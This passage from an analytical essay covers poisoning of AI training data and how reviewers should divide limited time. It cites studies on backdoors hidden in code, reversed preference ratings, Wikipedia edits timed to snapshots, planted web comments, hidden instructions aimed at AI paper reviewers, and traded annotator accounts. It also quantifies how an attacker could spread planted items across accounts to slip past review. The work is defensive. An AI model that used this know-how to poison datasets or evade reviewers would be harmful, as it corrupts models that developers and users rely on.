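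Code reviewers also seem to miss well-hidden attacks, though they catch crude ones. Participants in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) easily picked out examples from two cruder methods but couldn't distinguish the best-hidden ones from normal code. A similar study, *SABER* (2024), used only three graduate students as reviewers. Some tests measure only whether a text looks natural. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), three annotators sorted 40 planted and 160 clean texts into human-written and machine-generated. This is a poor substitute for testing whether reviewers can spot harmful examples, because a language model may now have written many of the honest contributions.

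Attack designers ran most of these tests and wanted to show that their attacks were well hidden, so they had little reason to look for unusually skilled readers. Participants also didn't know where an item came from or what else its contributor had sent, as a working reviewer might. In other respects the tests were easier than real work, because most participants knew about poisoning and planted items made up 1% to 20% of what they read.

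In Souly and colleagues' largest training sets, about 1 token in 620,000 belonged to a planted document. Given the average length of those documents, someone reading at an ordinary pace would need about 27 working years to come across one. The prevalence effect would presumably make that reader less likely to recognise it. None of these studies measured what share of such rare planted examples working reviewers catch at their normal speed.

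### False ratings that look like taste

Reading every rating may not help, because a false rating contains even less evidence of bad intent than a planted document. Developers train chatbots to write more like the answers that annotators prefer, so a dishonest annotator only has to choose the worse of two answers, without writing anything suspicious.

The standard model of these choices already expects honest people to disagree. It gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability

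$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, 27% of honest ratings still favour B. If the scores are equal, half of honest ratings favour B. A second annotator's disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that a rating was dishonest, especially when the two answers have similar scores.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only reverse ratings. They reversed 5% of the ratings in two public datasets to make chatbots write longer answers. Across three models, answers were 25% to 163% longer than when the same models were trained on the original ratings.

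Kusaka and colleagues then showed that the attacker could often manage with fewer reversed ratings. When a dataset contains far more comparisons than the model has features for scoring answers, many sets of reversals, of different sizes, lead to the same scores. Choosing a smaller set reduced the number of reversals by 8% to 30%, though in some cases it also weakened the effect. There was no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where holding back a fifth for testing left fewer comparisons than features. Under simplified assumptions, the mathematics also gives a minimum number of reversals for any given change in the scores. A developer could use this minimum to estimate how much damage an untrusted annotator might do.

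This attack needs far more than 250 items. Five percent is about 8,000 ratings in the larger dataset, and would be about 11,700 in Community Alignment, the entire output of 180 average annotators. The attacker in the experiment also had access to the whole dataset and could choose the most useful ratings to reverse, whereas a real annotator sees only their own tasks. A single dishonest annotator on a large project is therefore unlikely to have this effect, but a group working together, or someone inside the labelling company, might.

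A developer could look for annotators who nearly always prefer the longer answer, but some honest people like detailed answers, and removing them would narrow the range of opinion in the data. Measuring the finished model may be easier, since a large increase in answer length is obvious. A shift in political opinion is harder to find unless someone tests for it. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to shift a model's views, including on subjects the answers hadn't covered. A reviewer who read all of those answers might have found only opinions that many people sincerely hold.

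## How do contributors exploit overloaded reviewers?

A harmful item that a careful reader would catch may still get through if a hostile contributor submits it just before someone copies the data, at a stage where reviewers have little time, or under a name they trust. Some of these tactics have been used. People sell access to annotators' accounts, and an attacker spent more than two years gaining control of a widely used piece of software. Researchers have only shown that others could work, such as editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it. Much of the material that wears reviewers out comes from people who are careless or hoping for easy money and don't intend any sabotage.

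### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors mostly review changes after they appear. Carlini and colleagues studied edits to the English edition from January 2021 to June 2022. They found that, of the edits that editors reverted, about half lasted five minutes or less, but around 32% stayed up for more than an hour.

That delay matters because dataset builders download snapshots of Wikipedia instead of copying the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, produced two snapshots a month at that time. It took nearly a day to make each one and copied the articles in a regular order, so an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. A bad edit made shortly before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site ten minutes later.

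Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could carry a bad edit into a snapshot in this way. The share is below 32% because an attacker who can't predict the exact moment of the snapshot has to edit early, which gives editors more time to notice. The estimate uses conservative timing assumptions but doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its blocks on abusive accounts. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 bad articles into the snapshot would take about 3,850 edits in roughly a day, and editors might well notice a burst of that size. The researchers made no edits because they considered a live test unethical, and they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this scale.

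The risk was higher in many smaller editions. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were above the English figure, mainly because small snapshots run on a more predictable schedule. All of these estimates are based on edits that someone eventually reverted. A bad edit that nobody notices doesn't need to be timed to a snapshot, because it will appear in every later one.

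The proposed remedy is to hold each snapshot back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would also protect about 90% of them, unless the attacker kept restoring the bad edit. Neither measure would help much with articles that few people watch or edits that look correct to a human reader.

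Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. It has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia (2026) decided in January to publish a new kind of export and to release snapshots once a month instead of twice, which halves the opportunities for a timed edit. The new exports draw on a store of current pages that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025), so the old timing estimates may not apply to them. However, the older file of article texts, a common starting point for training data, remains available. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives more dependable service as the reason for the new system, and the plans mention neither poisoning nor a waiting period.

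Developers can themselves wait for editors to check new revisions before training on them. Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service for large users, attaches to each new revision an estimated probability that editors will revert it. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use this estimate to decide whether to accept an edit or wait for the next one. Customers still have to decide for themselves, since Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that such signals are not verdicts on whether an edit is good. A developer who uses the free snapshots could also check each article's public history a few weeks later and drop whatever editors had reverted by then. The text would be slightly older, which seems a small drawback for most training.

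### Rewriting after the first decision

Patent applicants can wait to show the claims they really want until the examiner has little time left. The US patent office gives examiners most of their time for the first decision on an application and much less for later ones. One examiner told GAO that applicants rewrite the entire set of claims after the first rejection, when the examiner has four hours left for the final one. The earlier search may then be of little use, because the examiner was looking for a different invention. An examiner who can't find a reason to reject the new claims has to allow them.

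In the patent office's survey in late fiscal 2023, examiners described applicants who begin with claims so broad that they obscure the invention and then amend them heavily. The examiners believed these applicants were trying to force the office into granting a patent.

Patent officials agreed this happens but offered an innocent explanation. A company often doesn't know at the time of filing whether an invention will sell, so it spends little on the first draft and pays for careful claims once they seem worth the money. I'd guess this explains a good share of cases. GAO recorded what examiners believe and didn't investigate applicants' motives, so the abuse remains an allegation. Whatever the motive, the examiner is short of time, and the claims that define the final patent may get a fraction of the attention the discarded ones received.

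The natural defence is to make review time depend on how much has changed. Examiners can ask their supervisors for more time, but one told GAO that supervisors usually give an extra hour or two. Other institutions, such as SocArXiv, treat a revision more like a new submission, and GitHub lets a project automatically cancel earlier approvals when a contributor adds further changes. Stack Overflow doesn't hold authors' edits to their own posts for review, so a developer may later collect a different version of a post from the one that was approved.

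### Hiding a document in a long list

Applicants also have to tell the patent office about earlier work they know to be relevant. Examiners in some of GAO's focus groups said applicants attach very long lists of earlier patents, knowing that nobody has time to read them all. The examiner could then miss a document on the list that should lead to the application being rejected.

Officials had a harmless explanation for this too. Applicants may fear that leaving something out will look like an attempt to deceive the office. An honest applicant with a nervous lawyer could therefore send the same list as someone trying to hide something in it.

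The office has tested how much the lists matter. In spring 2024, 36 experienced examiners gave 236 survey responses about them. For applications with more than 100 references, about 29% of the lists took less than an hour to review and 41% took three to four hours. In the next phase, one group of examiners didn't read the list until they had decided whether the invention deserved a patent. About 93% of them didn't change their first office action after reading it.

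This preliminary result suggests that the typical list adds little, so an examiner who skims it usually loses nothing. It is weaker evidence about deliberate hiding, because an examiner who overlooked the one important document would also have left the decision unchanged and counted towards the 93%. The test was also small. If the office split the 36 examiners evenly, the remaining 7% were one or two people.

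A reviewer could ask for a short list of the most relevant items, with a reason for each, and treat the rest as an appendix. Since January 2025, the patent office has instead charged applicants extra for lists of more than 50 references.

### Flooding the queue

A contributor can also use up reviewers' time by submitting a large number of items. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 items a day, and 1,000 arrive, of which 10 are bad. If the reviewers catch 80% of the bad items they read, two get through. Now suppose somebody sends 4,000 more items, all harmless. If the reviewers read a random fifth of the total and the organisation accepts the rest unread, they catch only 1.6 bad items on average, and 8.4 get through.

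The flood gets more bad items through only because the organisation accepts items nobody has read. If unread items had to wait, an average of 0.4 bad items a day would get through, fewer than before the flood. But the backlog would grow by 4,000 items a day, and honest contributors' work would be delayed with the rest. The flood would therefore still serve an attacker who only wants to stop the project from functioning.

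Most of the recent surge at preprint servers and software projects seems to have come from people with cheap writing tools and no plan to overwhelm anyone. Deliberate flooding would be easier on the open web, where a page's visitors can often add text of their own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

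$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues combine three figures: the share of pages with comments in a sample of 181,857 from Common Crawl, the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes an open dataset's filters. The result is 0.13% of pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in that dataset. They calculate that an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

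Graf and colleagues simulated all of this on stored copies of pages and posted nothing. They also counted every page with comments as open to the attacker, so the estimate doesn't allow for spam filters or site owners who delete comments. The developer's filters offered little specific protection against the pages that reached them. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with the original comments, a difference they didn't consider significant.

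For an attack to work, text that gets into the data must also influence the finished model. In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference, but later training on clean conversations removed much of it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

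At least one person has tried something similar in practice. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers. Website owners can set up their sites to pass this material on. The developer launched a Reddit forum for the service in February 2026 and wrote more than half of its posts, which suggests a small operation with an audience. It is unknown whether any of the text has reached a finished model. No human reviews the text before a crawler collects it, so the defence has to come from filters or from choosing which sites to trust.

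### Good writing as a worthless signal

Reviewers with little time look for signs of quality that are quick to check, and careful prose used to be one of them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what happened to that sign, using 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science) between January 2018 and June 2024. They used a program to flag abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write.

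They scored how complex the writing was with the Flesch reading ease formula, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Among preprints from 2023 onwards without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among AI-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to have been published. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference.

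A screener who still trusted elaborate prose would therefore favour the wrong papers within the AI-assisted group. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI assistance caused the difference. They ran their detector only on abstracts and probably missed authors who heavily edited the AI's text, and publication within 18 months is a rough measure of quality. The models of that period also wrote much worse than today's, so the pattern may have changed. I doubt polished prose has become a good sign of quality again, though, because it is now even easier to produce.

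This doesn't make AI assistance itself a sign of a bad paper. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 published articles in health informatics and found that AI-assisted ones had similar visibility and impact to the others. The study included only published articles, so it offers no evidence about rejected ones. Reviewers can learn little about a paper's quality from the author's use of a chatbot, and they can no longer learn much from good writing either.

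The burden on reviewers is clear in bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recounts how maintainers spend hours disproving AI-written reports that sound credible but contain invented evidence. Most of these reporters are probably just careless, hoping for a payment without having checked their claims, but a saboteur could pass for one of them. Reviewers can defend against this by asking for evidence that is harder to produce than prose, such as a working demonstration of the flaw. A contributor to a mathematics dataset could supply a proof that a computer can check, but there is no such test for an essay or an opinion.

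Some authors have gone further and targeted reviewers who rely on a chatbot to read papers for them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, reports that researchers have found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in public manuscripts. Unlike the timed Wikipedia edits, this abuse has been caught. In controlled experiments, researchers have also shifted AI reviewers' scores without improving a paper's evidence. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a changed score doesn't show that a conference would have made a different decision. Reviewers who read the paper as well as the chatbot's summary have some protection, but they save less time.

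### Accounts that belong to someone else

When reviewers can no longer judge a contribution by its text, they may rely more on who sent it. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical bug reports that had different outcomes on HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform. Reporters with higher reputations tended to get better outcomes. Reviewers may have given them the benefit of the doubt, or their reports may have contained details that the comparison missed. Relying on reputation is often sensible, but it assumes that the person who earned the reputation sent the work.

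That assumption fails in parts of the annotation industry. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on annotation platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. These platforms set pay by country, so an account in Spain or Canada is worth much more than one in Kenya or India. Some owners sell their accounts, and others let someone abroad do the work and share the pay.

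When a reporter posed as a Spanish resident, a man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account in the resident's name. He said he prepared ten such accounts a day. The reporter stopped when the platform asked for photo identification. An attempt to buy a finished account failed when the seller took $100, asked for another $50 and delivered nothing. The reporters then advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings, and six people in Kenya responded. One said the Canadian owner of another account paid 50%. Another, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

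So the trade exists, but sellers' claims are poor evidence of its size, and some of what they advertise evidently isn't real. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates accounts when it detects fraud. If the manager told the truth about the 40 blocked accounts, those checks seem to catch a good deal of fraud.

The buyers want wages, and many may do the work well. One of them told the reporters that accounts lose access for poor work, so he had good reason to be careful. The sales still put training data at risk because they make a project's records of its annotators unreliable. The person who passed the entrance test may not be the person who rates the answers, and a dismissed annotator can come back under another name. Two ratings that look independent may also come from the same team.

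In a project the size of Community Alignment, which had 3,603 annotators, a team with 40 accounts of average activity would supply about 1% of the ratings, well below the 5% that Kusaka and colleagues reversed. If the project assigned each item to two annotators at random, both would belong to the team for only about 1 item in 8,000. Random assignment therefore protects second opinions well when no team holds more than a small share of the accounts. It works much less well in a small project for a rare language, where one team might hold a tenth of the accounts.

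Identity checks at sign-up can't detect that an account owner has since handed over the password. Gold items placed throughout the work would show whether the current user is competent. They wouldn't catch a competent person with bad intentions, who can answer the gold items correctly and lie elsewhere.

### Pressure on a lone maintainer

A patient attacker can build trust by appearing to contribute honestly, without stealing an identity. The best-known example is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years it had a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes.

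In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan, who was already helping, gradually gained authority to approve changes and publish new versions. The complaining accounts had little other history, and many security researchers suspect they were part of the same operation. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

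In February 2024, Jia Tan, by then one of the reviewers, published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many servers. No other reviewer spotted it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it the following month while investigating why logins on a test system took about half a second longer than they should, a discovery that owed a lot to luck. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, whose maintainers quickly withdrew it.

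Collin was short of time, but his bigger problem was that he had no colleague to review Jia Tan's work independently or tell him that the complaints were unreasonable. Many projects require a second person to approve each change, including changes by trusted members. That rule would have made the attack harder but not impossible, because part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged release and not in the public source code. Projects can prevent such a mismatch by building releases automatically from the reviewed code. But a project with one maintainer has to find a second reviewer before it can require two-person approval, and Jia Tan was the obvious candidate in 2022.

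## How should limited reviewer time be divided?

Even if a project finds a second reviewer, as Lasse Collin needed to, the two reviewers can't read everything, so the project still has to decide what they should read.

### What a minute of review is worth

Reviewing an item is only useful if it changes the decision. If a project accepts whatever its reviewers don't reach, then reading a good item and accepting it leaves the data exactly as it was, and so does reading a bad item and missing the fault. The value of review time is therefore

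$$\text{value per minute} = \frac{\text{chance that review changes the decision} \times \text{harm avoided}}{\text{minutes needed}}$$

For such a project, the chance of a useful change is the chance that the item is bad times the chance that the reviewer recognises the fault. Suppose a long essay has a 30% chance of being bad, but a reviewer needs ten minutes to read it and recognises a fault only 20% of the time. The reviewer then catches an average of 0.006 bad essays per minute. A short factual answer may have only a 5% chance of being wrong, but if a reviewer can check it in half a minute and recognises 90% of errors, the reviewer catches 0.09 wrong answers per minute. If both errors do the same harm, the reviewer should start with the short answers, even though the essay is six times as likely to be bad. A full calculation would also subtract the harm done by rejecting good items.

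Facebook's planners have used a similar measure, which Makhijani and colleagues call "review value". It is based on how many people will probably see a post, how severe the suspected violation is and how long the review takes. Training examples have no viewers, so a developer would have to estimate how strongly each one could influence the model. An example in a small fine-tuning set probably deserves more time than a page in a web crawl.

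Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared this kind of rule with reading the most suspicious items first. They used 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims, half of which contained errors the researchers had introduced, and assumed that a reviewer could check 144. Their rule multiplied each answer's estimated risk by the ease of correcting it and the seriousness of the error, then divided by the effort of reviewing it. Nearly all the answers that each method selected were wrong. But the available evidence was enough to correct with certainty only about 43 of the answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by the rule.

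No person reviewed anything in this test, and the researchers set the scores for ease and severity. The result also shows a danger of favouring easy corrections. In one run, the rule left unread every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, and the combined severity of the unread errors was higher than under ranking by risk. Someone reviewing training data can discard a bad item without correcting it, so ease should be measured by how readily the reviewer can recognise the item as bad. A project that applied the rule mechanically would spend its time on obviously bad items and almost none on well-hidden poisoning. Reading for hidden poisoning is more worthwhile when finding one poisoned item leads to many others.

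### Checking by batch and by contributor

Factories have long used *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a delivery and uses the result to accept or reject the whole delivery. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied it to batches of labels. The project chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, then uses them to calculate how many labels to read and how many errors to allow. In the strictest version they tested, a batch with 1% errors had at least a 99% chance of passing, and a batch with 3% had at most a 10% chance.

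Checking whether a batch is good enough takes less reading than estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues simulated this check on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of 3,380 sentences of news text, 6.4% of which contained labelling errors. A fixed sample required 585 sentences, while estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have required at least 803. When the simulated reviewer read one sentence at a time and stopped as soon as the evidence was clear, 92 sentences were enough on average, and the batch almost always failed. The savings were smaller for a set of film reviews whose 2% error rate fell between the two chosen rates. Reading one at a time took 462 reviews on average instead of 682, and the batch passed in some runs and failed in others.

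Such a plan works for ordinary mistakes but is a poor defence against poisoning. If a batch of 25,000 items contains 250 planted ones, its error rate is 1%, and the strict plan is meant to let it pass. To stop poisoning, reviewers would have to investigate a batch as soon as they find a single planted item. If $q$ is the chance that they read and recognise any one bad item, and the batch contains $n$ of them, then

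$$\text{chance of catching at least one} = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose reviewers read 1% of items and recognise 90% of the bad ones they read, so that $q$ is 0.9%. An attacker who needs 250 planted items to survive has to submit about 252. If all of them come from one contributor, the reviewers have about a 90% chance of catching at least one, and can then check everything else that person sent. If the attacker uses 252 accounts with one item each, the reviewers still catch about two on average, but each catch exposes an account with nothing else in it.

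The attacker needs far fewer accounts than that. If a project removes everything from any account in which it catches a planted item, the average share of planted items that survive is $(1-q)^m$, where $m$ is the number per account. With 25 per account, about 80% survive, so the attacker needs roughly 313 items and 13 accounts. With 100 per account, 40% survive, so the attacker needs about 617 items but only seven accounts. One seller of annotation accounts claimed to prepare ten a day, so thirteen may not be hard to get. Checking by contributor therefore works much better if the project can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

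Reviewers should also be careful not to ban honest contributors over mistaken rejections. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good items and read ten of an honest contributor's 1,000 items, there is an 18% chance that they will reject at least one. After a rejection, reviewers should therefore read more of that person's work before deciding on a ban.

### Dividing 20,000 readings

Suppose a project receives 100,000 items and its reviewers have time for 20,000 readings. Newcomers sent 10,000 of the items, and 2% of those are bad. Established contributors sent the other 90,000, of which 0.1% are bad. That makes 200 bad items from newcomers and 90 from established contributors. Reviewers recognise 80% of the bad items they read, and the project accepts everything they don't reject.

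| How the project uses its 20,000 readings | Bad items caught from newcomers | Bad items caught from established contributors | Total out of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all items | 32 | 14 | 46 |
| Every newcomer's item once, and 10,000 random items from established contributors | 160 | 8 | 168 |
| Every newcomer's item twice | 192 | 0 | 192 |
| Every newcomer's item once, 9,000 of them again, and 1,000 random items from established contributors | 189 | 1 | 190 |

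Reading every item from newcomers once catches more than three times as many bad items as even coverage, with half the readings. The other 10,000 readings can go to a second reading of newcomers' items or a first reading of some items from established contributors. After the first reading, 40 bad items from newcomers remain, about 0.4% of what they sent. That is still four times the share among established contributors, so a second reading of newcomers' items catches 32 more bad items, compared with 8 if the same number of readings goes to established contributors.

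More generally, let $p_1$ be the share of bad items in the group that reviewers have already read, $p_2$ the share in the unread group, and $r$ a reviewer's recall. If the second reader catches a share $s$ of what the first one missed, then a second reading is worth more than wider coverage when

$$p_1(1-r)s > p_2 r$$

This assumes that an error in either group does equal harm and takes equally long to check. In the example, a second reading is better than wider coverage only if the second reader catches more than 20% of the first reader's misses. If the two err independently, the second catches 80% of them. But if most of the misses are items that nearly every reviewer would miss, the figure could easily fall below 20%. A second reader who has different knowledge or checks the item differently is therefore more useful than one with the same training.

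False alarms hardly affect this choice. If each reading wrongly rejects 2% of good items, the second and third plans in the table both reject nearly 400 good items. They differ in whose good items they reject, because reading established contributors' work would produce about 208 rejections, only 8 of them correct.

A project that worries about rejecting good items can have a second person check only the rejections. One reading of the newcomers' items would produce about 356 rejections, so the second check would take less than 2% of the total reading time. If the errors were independent, it would restore about 192 good items and let 32 bad ones back in. That seems worthwhile for a volunteer site, but probably not for a developer with more text than it needs.

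In real projects, reviewers don't know the share of bad items in each group beforehand, so they have to learn it as they go. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested an adaptive method on 100 simulated questions, where human labels corrected an AI's answers, and reported that the method matched the accuracy of an even split with 18–23% fewer labels. This gain is much smaller than in the example above, but the method had to produce accurate estimates across all the questions, whereas the reviewers in the example only have to find as many bad items as possible.

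### Why some checks must be random

Reading newcomers' items twice and established members' items not at all catches the most bad items, as long as contributors don't adapt to this policy. Once they notice it, anyone willing to build a good record first, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils, can submit bad items without review.

A project can reduce this risk by moving 1,000 readings from newcomers' items to a random selection of established contributors' items, which lowers the expected catch only from 192 to 190 (last row of the table). If an established contributor plants 250 items, the reviewers then have about an 89% chance of catching at least one, compared with no chance if there are no random checks.

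Reviewers may recognise fewer than 80% of bad items in a group where they expect almost none. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching the contributor would fall to about 75%. The project could mix the random items with newcomers' items and hide contributors' names, so that reviewers don't relax when they see a trusted name. Hiding names also removes information that might help reviewers, but they could look at the contributor's history after a first judgement.

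Game theorists have studied such problems since the early 1960s, when the US government commissioned work on arms control inspections. In an *inspection game*, an inspector can't check everything, and the other side adapts to the inspector's habits. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the idea with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors never check, passengers who care only about money stop buying tickets. If inspectors check everybody, everybody pays, and the transport company could save money by checking less. No fixed choice is stable, so the inspectors have to check at random, with probability

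$$p = \frac{\text{fare}}{\text{fine}}$$

At this rate, a passenger without a ticket pays on average as much in fines as the ticket would have cost. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, inspectors should check 5% of passengers.

Munich's checks came close to the recommended rate, but the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't truly random, partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Contributors can learn reviewers' habits too. If a project always reads the first ten items from each new account, an attacker will make sure those ten are excellent.

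A reviewer can also read a bad item and miss the fault. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes this possibility by giving each inspection a probability $\lambda$ of catching a violator. If $x$ is the chance of an inspection, $G$ is what the violator gains by escaping and $L$ is what the violator loses when caught, then cheating doesn't pay when

$$x\lambda > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Avenhaus derives an equivalent threshold for arms control. If reviewers read 1% of items and recognise 90% of the bad ones, the left side is 0.9%, so the threat of being caught deters someone from planting a single item only if they would lose more than 110 times what they hope to gain. If $\lambda$ is below the right-hand side, even reading every item won't deter them.

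Random checks are a much stronger threat against 250 items from one account, because the chance of catching at least one is about 90%. If one catch ruins the whole attack, the loss from being caught only has to exceed about a ninth of the gain from succeeding to deter the attacker. But a saboteur with a disposable account may have almost nothing to lose. Random checks are therefore more likely to deter annotators who want to keep their jobs than attackers who don't care about the job, although they can expose both.

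If an inspector has a fixed number of checks and the other side can count them, the other side will also know when none are left. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out how to spread the checks over time. Suppose a reviewer can check a contributor on only one of two days, and the contributor would lose as much from being caught as they would gain from cheating undetected. The reviewer should check on the first day with probability one third, and otherwise on the second. The probability is lower than one half because a contributor who sees a check on the first day knows that the second is safe. At one third, the contributor can expect to gain as much from cheating on the first day as from waiting and cheating on the second only if the check has already happened.

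In von Stengel's model, the best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspector has missed, which is useful because reviewers don't know that number. He also shows that an inspector does better by publicly committing to the random schedule. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any checks remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes risk a violation. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. A project could likewise announce what share of everyone's work it rechecks but keep the selection secret. If it draws each item independently, contributors also learn nothing about future checks by counting past ones.

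These results assume that the inspector catches every violation during a check and that a detected violation ends the game. In practice, reviewers miss some violations, and a banned contributor can return under another name. Random checks are still justified despite these problems, but they can't be expected to produce complete obedience. Avenhaus also notes that inspectors should check more where there is more to gain from cheating. A project might therefore recheck a larger share of the work done by people who can approve other contributors' changes.

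### What to send to a busy queue

When contributions keep arriving, a project has to decide which ones should join the queue for human review. Lykouris and Weng study a platform where a program decides immediately whether to keep or remove each post, and a person may later correct that decision. In their method, the program sends a post to the queue if

$$\beta r \ell \geq Q$$

$r$ is the expected harm from the program's decision in each period, $\ell$ is the number of periods for which people would see the post, $Q$ is the number of similar posts already waiting, and $\beta$ is a constant that the platform chooses. A post needs a higher expected harm to join a long queue, and almost any doubtful post can join an empty one.

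Simpler policies can fail badly. Lykouris and Weng give the example of a reviewer who can handle only half the posts that arrive. If the program sends no posts, the reviewer sits idle. If it sends all of them, the queue grows so long that people have stopped looking at posts by the time the reviewer gets to them. A fixed cutoff for risk can cause either problem, depending on what arrives.

In a simulation, reviewing capacity fell by more than three quarters for a fifth of the time. The new method stayed close to an ideal benchmark, while five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changes in capacity but not to the length of the queue. The model assumes that human reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long people will look at each post.

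Training data usually has a different kind of deadline. If a developer plans to finalize a dataset on a certain date, reviewing an item any time before then works equally well, but reviewing it afterwards is useless for that dataset. A fixed cutoff for which items get reviewed is still a mistake, because the right cutoff depends on how much reading time remains and how many doubtful items are likely to arrive.

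### What to read first

The order of review matters too. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rankings that platforms have used or considered. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability that they break a rule. Meta has multiplied that probability by recent views, and researchers there have considered multiplying it by predicted future views.

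All three can waste reviewers' time on posts that would soon have stopped doing harm anyway. In one example, one text and one video arrive in each period, and the only reviewer has time for one post per period. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in the first period, then has an equal chance of doing no more harm or doing 6 units in each of the next four periods. Ranking by future harm puts a new video first because its expected harm is 15 units, compared with 10 for a new text, and ranking by current harm also puts the video first. The reviewer therefore reviews only videos, and the texts do 10 units of harm per period in the long run.

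Letting each video wait for one period and reviewing it only if it becomes popular works better. Every video then does 3 units of harm, but the reviewer has time for half of the texts, and total harm falls to 8 units per period. Gocmen and colleagues built a practical ranking on this idea by capping how many predicted future views count towards a post's priority. With the cap, a small chance of enormous popularity no longer moves a post to the front of the queue before it shows any sign of becoming popular.

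They tested the ranking on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, with enough capacity to review between 1% and 20% of the videos. It led to at least 3.6% fewer views of rule-breaking videos than the existing methods. It needed 11–20% less reviewer time to match the two rankings that use views. The views were real, but the researchers assigned each video's probability of breaking a rule at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the videos counted as violations. The savings could be quite different where bad items are rare.

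Reviewers can sometimes learn more about a doubtful training example by waiting. An editor may revert a doubtful Wikipedia edit within a day, or reviewers may find problems in the same contributor's other work. If a project has time before its deadline, reviewers can therefore set some doubtful items aside and first read those they are unlikely to learn more about.

### Queues that nobody reaches

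Any strict ranking can leave the lowest-ranked items unread forever. Using simulated data, Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of dividing reviewers' time among three groups of queues at Facebook. In one, reviewers always took the most important group first. In the other, they spent 40% of their time on the middle group and the rest on the other two. The strict order produced more review value when there were few reviewers, but the fixed shares did better when there were more. Facebook obscured the scales of its graphs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

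Facebook's planners also tested a score that rises as an item waits. When the score rose faster, fewer items missed their deadlines, but urgent ones took longer. For training data, such a score would ensure that reviewers eventually reach some items that a program rates as safe. An attacker who knew the formula could still submit low-risk items just before the deadline, so the score doesn't replace random checks.

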